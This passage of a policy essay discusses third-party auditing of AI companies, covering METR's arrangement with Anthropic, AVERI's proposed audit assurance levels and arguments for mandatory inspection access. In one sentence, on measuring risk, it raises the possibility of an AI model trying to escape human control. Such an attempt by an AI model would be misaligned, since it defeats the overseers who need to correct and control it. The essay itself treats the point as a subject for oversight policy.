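In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that this arrangement can restrain Anthropic, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR had already disclosed these ties and that it shares an office building with some AI company staff. Gyges compares METR with accountants, whose rules would require them to decline an audit over some personal relationships. METR's published criticisms show that it will disagree with Anthropic, but it cannot make Anthropic change anything.

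Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. It has also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Under such a pledge, the company still chooses the auditor and negotiates the terms.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants to make such inspections more uniform. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit with some access to non-public information. The highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for developers of the most advanced models and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading companies.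 If the level were stated, readers could judge how much an auditor could have missed, which they can't do from a phrase such as "independently reviewed".

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, thinks much of this is premature. An accountant can compare a company's books with agreed rules, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that standards cannot develop if everyone must rely on an evaluator's private judgement, and that companies should publish more of the evidence. Neither proposal replaces the other, because auditors can already check factual claims, such as whether a company deleted a dataset, while researchers can use published evidence to develop better tests for harder questions.

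### Should access be mandatory?

The main argument for mandatory access is that voluntary inspection covers only willing companies and the questions they agree to. Clearview joined a public accuracy test years after police began using its software, and no one has publicly tested its complete database. The people in its photographs did not choose to deal with the company, so they could not have demanded an inspection as customers. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) similarly argues for disclosure because large technology companies control information that people need as consumers and citizens.

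Secrecy is a good reason to limit what auditors publish, but a weaker reason to keep them out. Confidential access lets outsiders check a company's claims without revealing its methods to competitors. The drawback is that other experts may be unable to examine the evidence, as happened with most of the best evidence in the November assessment. A law could reduce this problem by having someone outside the company decide which redactions are justified, and by requiring auditors to state which conclusions depend on hidden evidence.

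The risk of leaks is a stronger objection to sharing a model's weights than to searching its training data. Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests that a company can manage this risk by giving a few inspectors company equipment, though so few people can check only a limited amount.

The burden depends on what the law requires. SpeakLeash, a volunteer-driven Polish project, published an EU summary, so the largest companies should be able to complete the form too. A full audit costs far more. It makes sense to require one only where a failure could do great harm, and to fit it to the system. For Clearview, an auditor could submit the kinds of pictures police use, including pictures of people known to be absent from the database, and count how often the software suggests the wrong person. The auditor would need access to the working service, but not to Clearview's code.

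Legislators may weaken existing inspection powers before they add new ones. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would have replaced significant parts of state AI law. Any new right of inspection would need a penalty that companies cannot ignore. Regulators can threaten most AI developers with exclusion from a valuable market, but Clearview had no European customers to lose.
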